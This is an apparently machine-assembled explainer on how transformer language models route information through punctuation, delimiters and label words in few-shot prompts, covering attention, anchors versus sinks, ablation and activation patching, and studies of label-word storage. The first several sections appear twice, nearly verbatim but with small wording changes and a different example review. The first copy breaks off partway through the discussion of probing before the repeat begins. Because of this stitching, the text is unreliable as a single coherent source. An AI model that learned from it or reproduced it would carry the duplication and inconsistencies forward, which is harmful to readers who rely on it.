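# How delimiters, punctuation and label words route information in transformer language models

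## How attention moves information between tokens, and how researchers trace it

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as words, parts of words, punctuation marks and newlines. Most tokens carry some meaning of their own, but delimiters, or separators, mark boundaries. A comma ends a clause, a newline ends a line, and a colon separates the label "Answer" from the answer itself. Researchers have found that some models store information about a whole clause, or a whole worked example, at the token that closes it. They have also found that some punctuation receives heavy attention but contributes almost nothing, and that changing a single separator in some prompts shifts accuracy by tens of percentage points. Working out which of these tokens carry content requires knowing how a transformer passes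 information between tokens and which experiments can detect it.

### Attention, the causal mask and the cache

The model starts by giving each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe each layer as adding two things to a representation h (a rescaling step aside):

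h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. Because attention and the MLP both add to the existing representation, a period's representation starts as the vector for a period and can end up holding a good deal of information about the sentence before it.

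Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, put this in one formula:

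Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the tokens' queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps them in a range where training works well. Softmax then replaces each score s in a row with exp(s) and divides by the row's total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in a row are never negative and sum to one, so a head's output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. Another matrix maps that average to the same length as the token's representation, and the layer adds the result to that representation.

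The sum-to-one rule matters a great deal for punctuation because a head must assign its full attention weight even when no token in the text is useful to it.

Models that generate text add a restriction called the causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is zero, those positions get no weight. The first token can therefore attend only to itself.

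The mask also reduces the computation needed to generate text. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, a token's keys and values stay the same once the model has computed them. Software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache and computes only the query, key and value for each new token. The cache takes up more memory with every token, so some researchers have tried keeping the entries for separators and discarding much of the rest.

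### Where a segment closes

In the sentence "The plot drags badly.", a head at "plot" can attend to only the first two words. A head at "badly" can attend to all four, but nothing yet shows that the sentence is over. The period is the first position from which a head can attend to the whole sentence, including its end mark. Summarizing the sentence at the period and using that summary would take at least two layers. In one layer, a head at the period gathers information from the words, and in a later layer, heads at later tokens read it from the period. Those later tokens could also attend to the words directly, but with the summary they need to read only one token, and every later token can use it.

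This argument shows only that the closing token is a convenient place to collect information; whether a given model uses it has to be tested. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found models that collect information at commas and periods, among other places, and named the pattern the "summarization motif". The argument also depends on a causal mask, which prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. BERT, an older transformer that supplies much of the early evidence on punctuation, has no causal mask. Every token can draw on every other, so a period's position gives it no special advantage.

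The same reasoning applies to prompts that contain demonstrations, which are worked examples placed ahead of the real question. Here is a prompt with two of them, for the task of judging film reviews:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Answer: Positive

Review: The plot drags badly.
Answer: Negative

Review: I would watch it again.
Answer:
```

| Role | Tokens in this prompt |
|---|---|
| Review text | "A warm and funny film", "The plot drags badly", "I would watch it again" |
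| Label words | "Positive", "Negative" |
| Template tokens | "Review", "Answer", the colons after them, the newlines |
| Delimiters | the periods, the colons, the single newlines, the blank lines between examples |
| Target position | the last colon, where the model predicts the missing label |

These roles can overlap. A newline functions as a delimiter, and it is also a template token because it recurs in the same slot of every example. A period in a review belongs to the review rather than the template. Sources also define the categories differently. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) count everything before the label word in a demonstration, including the template, as its "text part".

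The causal mask lets each of these tokens draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The colon before "Positive" can therefore draw on the review but not its label, while "Positive" and the newline after it can draw on both. "Negative" can draw on the entire first demonstration as well as its own.

### Anchors, sinks and the size of the value vector

Wang and colleagues use "anchors" for label words that, they argue, collect information from a demonstration in the early layers and supply it to the prediction in the later ones. The term can apply to any token whose representation gathers information from earlier text and is later read for that information. In a plot of attention weights, an anchor can look like an attention sink, which is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants.

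A token can receive most of a head's attention weight and still contribute little to its output. Suppose a head at the target position puts weight 0.8 on a newline whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on "Positive", whose value vector has length 5. The newline adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, and "Positive" adds one of length 0.5. The label word contributes about six times as much as the newline, even though it has an eighth of the weight.

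Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method. They rewrote the output of a head for token i as a sum over the tokens j that it draws on:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

One study measured how much token j contributes to token i by the length of the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), instead of by the attention weight αᵢⱼ alone. Here f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has acted on it. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's heads gave very large weights to commas, periods and the special markers that open the input and close each paragraph, but the contributions of all these tokens were generally small by the new measure. The rank correlation between αᵢⱼ and the length of f(xⱼ) was −0.69 for the marker that closes a paragraph, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Large weights were therefore paired with short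 vectors much less consistently for real punctuation than for BERT's artificial separator.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector identifies tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output. A large result doesn't prove that a token is an anchor, meaning one that passes information about the text to later tokens, because length doesn't measure a vector's direction or content. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector that is the same on every input changes the output a lot but carries no information about the text. A token can also be both an anchor and an attention sink, since one period might supply content to some heads and absorb spare attention in others.

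### What each kind of evidence can prove

Researchers trace information through a model with five main tools, which differ a good deal in what they can establish. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they are attention maps, gradient saliency, decoding, ablation and activation patching.

An attention map plots a head's attention weights, which show where the head draws from but not how large the value vectors are or whether later layers use the result. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount that early studies treated these maps as explanations until others found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. The maps are still a good source of hypotheses.

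Gradient saliency brings in the output. Wang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the rate at which the model's loss (its error on the task) changes with that weight, and summed over the heads of a layer:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Aₕ is head h's matrix of attention weights, L is the loss, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of I estimates how much the loss would change if that one connection were removed. The estimate is a linear extrapolation from the slope of the loss at a single point. Li and Janson (2024) object in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that such measures are local and can misjudge a component's importance in strongly nonlinear models such as transformers.

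Decoding, or probing, tests whether a representation contains particular information. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a review, from the representation. If the classifier succeeds on the representation at a period, the information is present there, but *Probing Classifiers* leaves open whether the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that takes three numbers i, j and k and computes i + j, i + j + k and k in three hidden units. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, even though the output depends only on the second. Decoding improves on saliency only by identifying content, and unlike saliency, it does not concern the output.

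## How attention moves information between tokens, and how researchers trace it

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or newlines. Most tokens carry some meaning of their own, but delimiters, or separators, mark boundaries. A comma ends a clause, a newline ends a line, and a colon separates the label "Answer" from the answer itself. Researchers have found that some models store information about a whole clause or worked example at the token that closes it. They have also found that some punctuation receives heavy attention but contributes almost nothing, and that changing a single separator in a prompt can shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. Working out which of these tokens carry content requires some knowledge of how a transformer passes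 information between tokens and which experiments can detect it.

### Attention, the causal mask and the cache

The model starts by giving each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors, and a token's vector at a given layer is its representation there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe each layer as adding two things to a representation h (a rescaling step aside):

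h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that processes each position separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another. Attention and the MLP both add their outputs to a token's existing representation. A period's representation therefore starts as the vector for a period and can end up holding a good deal of information about the sentence before it.

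Each layer runs several attention heads side by side. A head multiplies each token's representation by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the second token's value flows to the first. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, put this in one formula:

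Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one row per token, and d is the length of a key. The entry of QKᵀ in row i and column j is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and dividing by √d keeps them in a range where training works well. Softmax then replaces each score s in a row with exp(s) and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights in a row are never negative and sum to one, so a head's output for a token is a weighted average of value vectors. Another matrix maps that average back to the width of the token's representation, and the layer adds the result to that representation.

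The sum-to-one rule matters a great deal for punctuation because a head must distribute its full attention weight even when no token in the text is useful to it.

Models that generate text add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those positions zero weight because exp(−∞) is zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself.

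The mask also reduces the computation needed for generation. Later tokens cannot alter earlier ones, so a token's keys and values are final once the model has computed them. Software stores them in the key-value (KV) cache and computes only the query, key and value of each new token. The cache grows with every token, so some researchers have tried keeping the separators' keys and values and discarding much of the rest.

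### Where a segment closes

In the sentence "The plot drags badly.", a head at "plot" can attend to only the first two words. A head at "badly" can attend to all four, but nothing yet shows that the sentence is over. The period is the first position from which a head can attend to the complete segment, including its end mark. Summarizing the sentence at the period and using that summary later would take at least two layers. In one layer, a head at the period would copy information from the words, and in a later layer, heads at later tokens would attend to the period. Those tokens could also attend to the words directly, but the period would let each of them get the information from one position instead of four.

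This argument shows only that the closing token is a convenient place to collect information; whether a given model uses it has to be tested. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found models that collect information at commas and periods, among other places, and named the pattern the "summarization motif". The argument also assumes a causal mask, which prevents tokens from drawing on later ones. BERT, an older transformer that supplies some of the early evidence on punctuation, has no causal mask. Every token can draw on every other, so a period's position gives it no special advantage.

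The same reasoning applies to prompts that contain demonstrations, which are worked examples that come before the real question. Here is a prompt with two of them, for the task of judging film reviews:

```
Review: A warm and funny film.
Answer: Positive

Review: The plot drags badly.
Answer: Negative

Review: I loved every minute.
Answer:
```

| Role | Tokens in this prompt |
|---|---|
| Review text | "A warm and funny film", "The plot drags badly", "I loved every minute" |
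| Label words | "Positive", "Negative" |
| Template tokens | "Review", "Answer", the colons after them, the newlines |
| Delimiters | the periods, the colons, the single newlines, the blank lines between examples |
| Target position | the last colon, where the model predicts the missing label |

These roles overlap. A newline is both a delimiter and a template token, because it recurs in the same slot of every example, while a period in a review is part of the review's text and appears only if the reviewer typed it. Sources also define the categories differently. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) count everything before the label word in a demonstration as its "text part", including the template.

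The causal mask limits each of these tokens to information from itself and earlier tokens. The colon before "Positive" can contain information about the review but not its label, while "Positive" and the newline after it can contain information about both. "Negative" can contain information from the entire first demonstration as well as its own.

### Anchors, sinks and the size of the value vector

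Wang and colleagues used the term "anchors" for label words that, on their account, collect information from a demonstration in the early layers and supply it to the prediction in the later ones. The term can apply to any token whose representation gathers information from earlier text and passes it on to later tokens. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants, and it can look the same as an anchor in a plot of attention weights.

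A token can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute little to its output. Suppose a head at the target position puts weight 0.8 on a newline whose value vector has length 0.1, and weight 0.1 on "Positive", whose value vector has length 5. The newline adds a vector of length 0.08 to the output, and "Positive" adds one of length 0.5. The label word contributes about six times as much as the newline, with an eighth of the weight.

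Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this into a method. They rewrote the output of a head for token i as a sum over the tokens j that it draws on:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

In an attention head, token j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the output for token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has been applied. Researchers measured the length of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) instead of αᵢⱼ alone. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, BERT's heads gave very large weights to commas, periods and the special markers that open the input and close each paragraph, but the contributions of all these tokens were generally small by the new measure. The rank correlation between attention weight and the length of f(xⱼ) was −0.69 for the marker that closes a paragraph, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.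 Larger weights were therefore paired with shorter vectors much less consistently for commas and periods than for the closing marker.

Weighting attention by the length of each token's value vector helps identify tokens that receive a lot of attention but contribute little to the output. It can't show that a token is an anchor, one that passes on information about the text, because it ignores the vector's direction and content. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector that is the same on every input can change the output a lot without carrying any information about the text. A token can also be both an anchor and an attention sink, since one period might supply content to some heads and absorb spare attention in others.

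### What each kind of evidence can prove

Researchers trace information through a model with five main tools, in rough order of strength: attention maps, gradient saliency, decoding, ablation and activation patching.

An attention map plots a head's attention weights, which show the tokens it draws from but not the size of their value vectors or what later layers do with the result. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how early studies treated these maps as explanations, until others found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. The maps are still a good source of hypotheses.

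Gradient saliency brings in the output. Wang and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the rate at which the model's loss (its error on the task) changes with that weight, and summed over the heads of a layer:

I = | Σₕ Aₕ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕ |

Aₕ is head h's matrix of attention weights, L is the loss, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Each entry of I estimates how much the loss would change if that connection were removed, using a linear extrapolation from the gradient at a single point. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradient measures are local and can misjudge a component's importance in a strongly nonlinear model such as a transformer.

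Decoding, or probing, means training a small classifier to predict some property, such as the sentiment of a review, from a representation. If the classifier succeeds on the representation at a period, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, treats this limitation as central. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes i + j, i + j + k and k in three hidden units. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but only the second unit affects the output. Probing identifies what information a representation contains, which saliency does not, but saliency at least concerns the model's output.

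Ablation tests whether part of a model is necessary for a behaviour. A researcher deletes, zeroes or averages a representation, or blocks chosen attention connections, and checks how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary if the behaviour disappears when the component is removed, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. The way a connection is blocked also matters. Setting its weight to zero after the softmax leaves a row that sums to less than one, while setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens.

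A component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) located the attention heads and MLPs that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. Removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set when they used one method of finding the sets, and by 5.4 points more when they used another. Researchers who claim that a model depends on its commas should therefore also test the effect of removing something else of the same size.

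### Why zeroing misleads, and what patching adds

Zeroing a component's output does more than remove information, because later layers do not treat a vector of zeros as "nothing here", and ordinary representations may never come near it. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, which is the loss of information the component carried, from spoofing, in which false information makes the model process the input as if it were some other text, or in a way that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. They tested GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the loss that zeroing caused. Neither replacement carries any information about the input, so the other nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing was due to spoofing.

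Mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many texts, is gentler, though replacing it with the best constant did only a third as much damage as using the mean. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation removes whatever varies between texts and keeps whatever stays constant. Comparing the two ablations is therefore useful for studying punctuation. If zeroing the commas severely damages a model's performance and averaging them does not, the model probably relies on something fixed at the comma, which fits a sink much better than an anchor.

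Activation patching replaces a representation with one the model computed on a different text. A researcher first runs the model on the sample prompt, whose final review is "I loved every minute.", and saves the representations. The researcher then changes "loved" to "hated" and runs the model again, replacing the representation of the final review's period at one layer with the saved one. If the prediction changes from "Negative" to "Positive", the period's saved representation contained the review's sentiment at that layer, and its effect was strong enough to outweigh "hated", which later tokens can still attend to directly.

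Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Denoising, the method used here, copies activations from the clean run into the altered one to test whether the patch is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies activations from the altered run into the clean one to test whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. This sense of sufficiency is weaker than the definition above, since the rest of the model is still running and contributing to the behaviour.

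Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose a model stores the verdict on a review at both the period and the newline after it, and needs only one copy. Noising either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model instead needs one piece of information from the period and another from a label word, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, which would be wrong in this second case. Other components can also compensate for an ablated one, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which they made up about 70% of its contribution.

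Patching has a problem similar to spoofing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions push representations outside their natural range. This shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it can make results misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs don't. Using close pairs such as "loved" and "hated" limits the risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the replacement.

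Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) compared single-site patching with patching two sites at once in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of 185 runs, the interaction they predicted was more than ten times as visible under joint patching. The missed interaction can still be small. When they directly tested one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%. If a prompt has many periods, newlines and label words that may hold copies of the same information, it is safer to patch them separately and then together.

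## Label words in few-shot classification prompts

In the film-review prompt, "Positive" and "Negative" are the only tokens that name an answer, and each comes straight after the review it describes. This makes them a natural place to look for a stored record of each demonstration. In 2023, Wang and colleagues studied how label words contribute to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the demonstrations in its prompt without any change to its weights. Their anchor hypothesis is that label words gather information from the demonstrations in the early layers, and the target position reads it from them in the later layers.

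They tested both halves of this hypothesis on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters), which are small and old by current standards. They used four datasets: SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews), TREC (question types), AGNews (news topics) and EmoContext (emotions in dialogue). Most prompts had one demonstration per class, so an SST-2 prompt contained two label words and a TREC prompt contained six.

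### Saliency into and out of the label words

The hypothesis came from gradient saliency. Let I_l(i, j) be the saliency score in layer l for the connection that carries information from token j to token i. Let p₁ to p_C be the label words and q the target position. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over three groups of connections:

- S_wp: the mean of I_l(p_k, j) over every label word p_k and every token j before it
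- S_pq: the mean of I_l(q, p_k) over every label word p_k
- S_ww: the mean of I_l(i, j) over all the remaining pairs in which j comes before i

S_wp measures information flow into the label words, S_pq measures the flow from them to the target, and S_ww is the baseline. S_wp was high and S_pq was low in the early layers, but S_pq was the largest of the three in the later layers. S_wp and S_pq both usually exceeded S_ww.

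S_ww is a weak baseline, though, because most of its connections join ordinary words that have little bearing on the answer. It also includes the connections from colons and newlines to the target position, so if one colon mattered as much as a label word, the average would not show it.

### Blocking attention into the label words

To test the first half of the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues zeroed the attention weights from each label word to all earlier tokens in either the first or last five layers. They then counted how often the model still chose the same label and measured how far its five most likely next words overlapped with the original five. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the output considerably. The output barely changed when they blocked it in the last five layers, or when they isolated randomly chosen non-label words instead.

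The block was an intervention, unlike the saliency scores, but it does not make clear what the model lost. On one AGNews article, GPT's five most likely next tokens were originally "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". After the block they were a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A". The model no longer favored topic words, but the classification did not change, because "World" still scored higher than the other three labels. The zeroed weights may also have caused some spoofing. The random words only partly control for that, because the target position may draw little information from them.

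The evidence for the second half was a correlation. Wang and colleagues treated the attention from the target position to each label word, summed over a layer's heads, as a score for that label. They compared the scores with the model's choices using the AUC, which is the probability that a label gets a higher score in a case where the model chose it than in a case where it did not. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC approached 0.8 in the later layers of both models. This test did not alter the attention, so it does not show that attention caused the choices. The target's representation might already have favored "Positive" for some other reason, which then increased its attention to the word "Positive".

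Both patterns also appeared in LLaMA-33B on SST-2 with "A" and "B" as labels, so the effect does not require label words with a helpful meaning. GPT2-XL and GPT-J do little better than chance with these labels, but LLaMA-33B reached 83.0% accuracy with eight demonstrations per class.

### Re-weighting the label words

If attention to a label word tracks the model's choice, the attention step looks like a classifier. Write x̂ for the target's query vector divided by √d, and kᵢ for the key of label word i. Then

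Pr(Y = i) ≈ A(q, pᵢ) = exp(kᵢ · x̂) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · x̂)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the target can attend to. Dividing the weight for label i by the weight for the last label, C, cancels the sum:

log [A(q, pᵢ) / A(q, p_C)] = (kᵢ − k_C) · x̂

Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, models the same log ratio as β₀ⁱ + βᵢ · x. The difference between the two keys does the job of the coefficients βᵢ, but attention has nothing that corresponds to the intercept β₀ⁱ. Wang and colleagues supplied one by multiplying the attention weight:

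Â(q, pᵢ) = exp(β₀ⁱ) A(q, pᵢ)

They learned a separate β₀ⁱ for each label word in each head and layer, and kept the model's own weights fixed. Accuracy in GPT2-XL, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoContext | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five per class (three on AGNews) | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
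| One per class, re-weighted | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The rise from 51.90 to 68.64 overstates the gain available without more data, because the method trains on four extra labelled examples per class. The baseline in the second row puts extra examples in the prompt instead. Re-weighting beats it by even more, partly because GPT2-XL did badly with the longer prompts, losing about 21 points on AGNews.

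Neither baseline involves training, so the table is not evidence that training a few parameters on the label words works better than training them elsewhere. The EmoContext result is also suspect because 15.44% is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four classes, which suggests a strong bias toward the wrong labels. A learned multiplier for each label can correct such a bias, as calibration methods do without training, even if each label word carries only its own identity. The gain is consistent with the target taking information from the label words, but it is weak evidence that they store anything about the demonstrations.

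### Keeping only the label words and the template

Wang and colleagues tested storage more directly by compressing the demonstrations. They ran them through the model once, kept the representations of a few tokens at every layer, and placed those in front of each new question. Keeping only the label words failed because the model then gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label, so they had to keep the template tokens as well.

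With the saved representations of both the template and the label words, GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.82% to 55.59%, while GPT2-XL's fell from 51.90% to 45.04%. Giving GPT-J the text of the template and labels without the reviews resulted in 40.83% accuracy. The saved representations therefore contained information from the reviews that the text alone lacked.

It is harder to say how much of the information was at the label words. Wang and colleagues kept the template but replaced the label words' representations with those of randomly chosen other words. GPT-J's accuracy averaged 31.51%, but the best of 20 random selections reached 52.34%, only about three points behind the label words. Some other tokens therefore seem to do nearly as well on accuracy alone. The label words preserved the model's behaviour much better, with the compressed model agreeing with the original on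 89.06% of labels, against 71.10% for the best random selection. Compression made inference between 1.1 and 2.9 times faster, with the largest gains on the long AGNews demonstrations.

### Similar keys and confused answers

The classifier view also predicts which answers the model will confuse. If two label words have similar keys, the target will attend to both about equally, whatever its query. Wang and colleagues checked this on the 500 test questions of TREC.

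A difference between two keys can help distinguish questions only if it lies in a direction along which the queries vary. They found the ten directions in which the target's queries varied most, projected each label word's key onto them, and scaled each projection by the spread of the queries in that direction. Their predicted confusion score for two label words was the distance between the scaled projections divided by the largest such distance, with 0 meaning the most confusion. The actual score was the AUC, which again measured how well GPT2-XL's probabilities separated the two classes, using only questions that belonged to either one.

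The method identified the most confused pair, Description and Entity, and did reasonably well on Entity–Abbreviation and Description–Abbreviation. The comparison is based on two heat maps from one dataset and one model. It also shows only a correlation, because "Description" and "Entity" are vague words for overlapping categories, which could cause both the similar keys and the errors.

### What a label word stores

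Later work has confirmed that the target position draws information from the label words, but it has revised the account of what they store and when they receive it.

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, objected that averaging over the heads in a layer hides what individual heads do. Using the labels "foo" and "bar" on five datasets, they found 12 important heads in each of two models, Llama-7B and GPT-J. Six of the heads push toward "foo" and six toward "bar". Removing the heads that promote the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Disabling Llama-7B's six "foo" heads took accuracy from 86.0% to almost zero when "foo" was correct, but raised it from 89.0% to 99.2% when "bar" was. These heads carry particular labels to the output, so the drop in average accuracy does not show a general collapse of in-context learning. Yu and Ananiadou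 proposed that the value vector at a label word holds the label, and that the match between query and key determines how much of it is copied.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested that division by patching keys and values separately in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used prompts with up to twelve demonstrations and arbitrary labels, and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the correct label over the other by about 2.7.

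One experiment exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompts and left the sentences unchanged, which reverses the correct answer. In Qwen3-4B, patching only the values at the label words in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect. A second experiment kept the labels and replaced a demonstration's sentence with one from the opposite class. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, and patching only the keys at the label words in the same layers reproduced 2.35 nats of that drop. Using a different sentence from the same class moved the margin by only 0.08 nats. For two-class prompts, a label word's value encodes which label it is, and its key encodes the class of the sentence before it. Other details of the sentence may be present there, but they have little effect on the answer.

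An earlier experiment by Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, supports the same conclusion. They gave LLaMA-7B strings of letters with the answer 1 for strings of six or more characters and 0 for shorter ones. They then copied the representations at the answer tokens into a prompt whose demonstrations had random answers. Accuracy on simple strings rose to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing and 78% for the normal prompt. Copying the representation at the final position instead gave 57%, or 61% when they averaged it over many prompts. (On a similar task with single digits, the averaged version did slightly better than the answer tokens.) Accuracy barely fell when they erased the information about string length from the answer tokens in the middle layers, so by then the useful content was something more abstract than the length.

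Models seem to encode the full text of a review at the token just before its label, such as the colon in "Label:". In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) compared token representations in Llama 3 and Falcon models with sentence embeddings from a separate encoder. The token before the label matched best, while the label words matched poorly. Cho and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the text at the colon, then merges that encoding into the label word, and later retrieves it from there. The attention heads that did the merging attended to the colon just as much when the label was wrong.

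Results from other models also point to middle layers, well past the first five that mattered so much in GPT2-XL. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao found that about twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 of 36 write the class into the label word. In Llama-3.2-3B, patching had a clear effect in layers 7 to 20 of 28 and almost none before that. Both findings could be right, since the models and labels differ, but blocking in GPT2-XL's early layers may have mainly damaged something other than the class, such as the model's ability to predict that a label should come next.

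Gao and Gao also manually added the class direction at the label words, using rules that the models do not learn from demonstrations, such as whether a word has an even number of letters. This raised accuracy from 50% to 71%, so the later layers could use the class information once it was present.

### How much of the answer depends on them

Cho and colleagues ran the intervention that the 2023 work lacked, by cutting the connections from the label words to the target position. In Llama 3 8B with four demonstrations, the baseline accuracy was 68.55%, and each cut applied to all layers:

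| Connection removed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Demonstration text to the token before its label | −30.60 |
| Token before the label to the label word | −3.42 |
| Label words to the target position | −10.22 |
| No cut, but no demonstrations in the prompt | −17.90 |

Cutting the same number of random connections instead of the label-to-target ones changed accuracy by only 0.06 points. The demonstrations raise accuracy by 17.90 points, and a little over half of that gain disappears when the connections from the label words to the target are cut. The rest must come through other routes. One runs between the tokens before the labels, and cutting it lowered accuracy by 1.56 points. The link from the colon to the label word matters surprisingly little, given that it is a central step in the proposed mechanism. The first cut had an unexpectedly large effect, lowering accuracy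 more than having no demonstrations at all, probably because it misled the model as well as depriving it of information.

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether the route through the examples' answers is sufficient, using Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They let information flow from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs and the new question to the final position. They replaced the keys and values everywhere else with those from a prompt of random words. The 2B model kept at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capital cities. When the prompt had ten examples, adding connections between them brought accuracy to at least 90% of normal on all five tasks.

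Those extra connections matter most when individual examples are ambiguous. "Put" is the same in the present and past tense, so a demonstration with "put" fits both "give the past tense" and "copy the word". With seven such verbs among ten examples, the full model scored 95% and the restricted one 56%. This gap is not explained by an account in which each label word only summarizes its own demonstration. Bakalova and colleagues found that the unambiguous examples needed information about the ambiguous ones to override them.

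The meaning of the label words also affects the prediction. Gao and Gao ran the same prompts with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", then with the two words swapped. Adding and subtracting the two margins separates the effect of the demonstrations from the effect of the words' meaning. In Qwen3-4B, the demonstrations contributed 2.87 nats and meaning contributed 2.52, and the effect of meaning did not pass through the heads that read the label words. Much of GPT2-XL's behavior with "Positive" and "Sports" may have had little to do with stored demonstrations. Across Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the effect of the demonstrations grew from 1.07 to 3.90 nats, faster than the effect of meaning.

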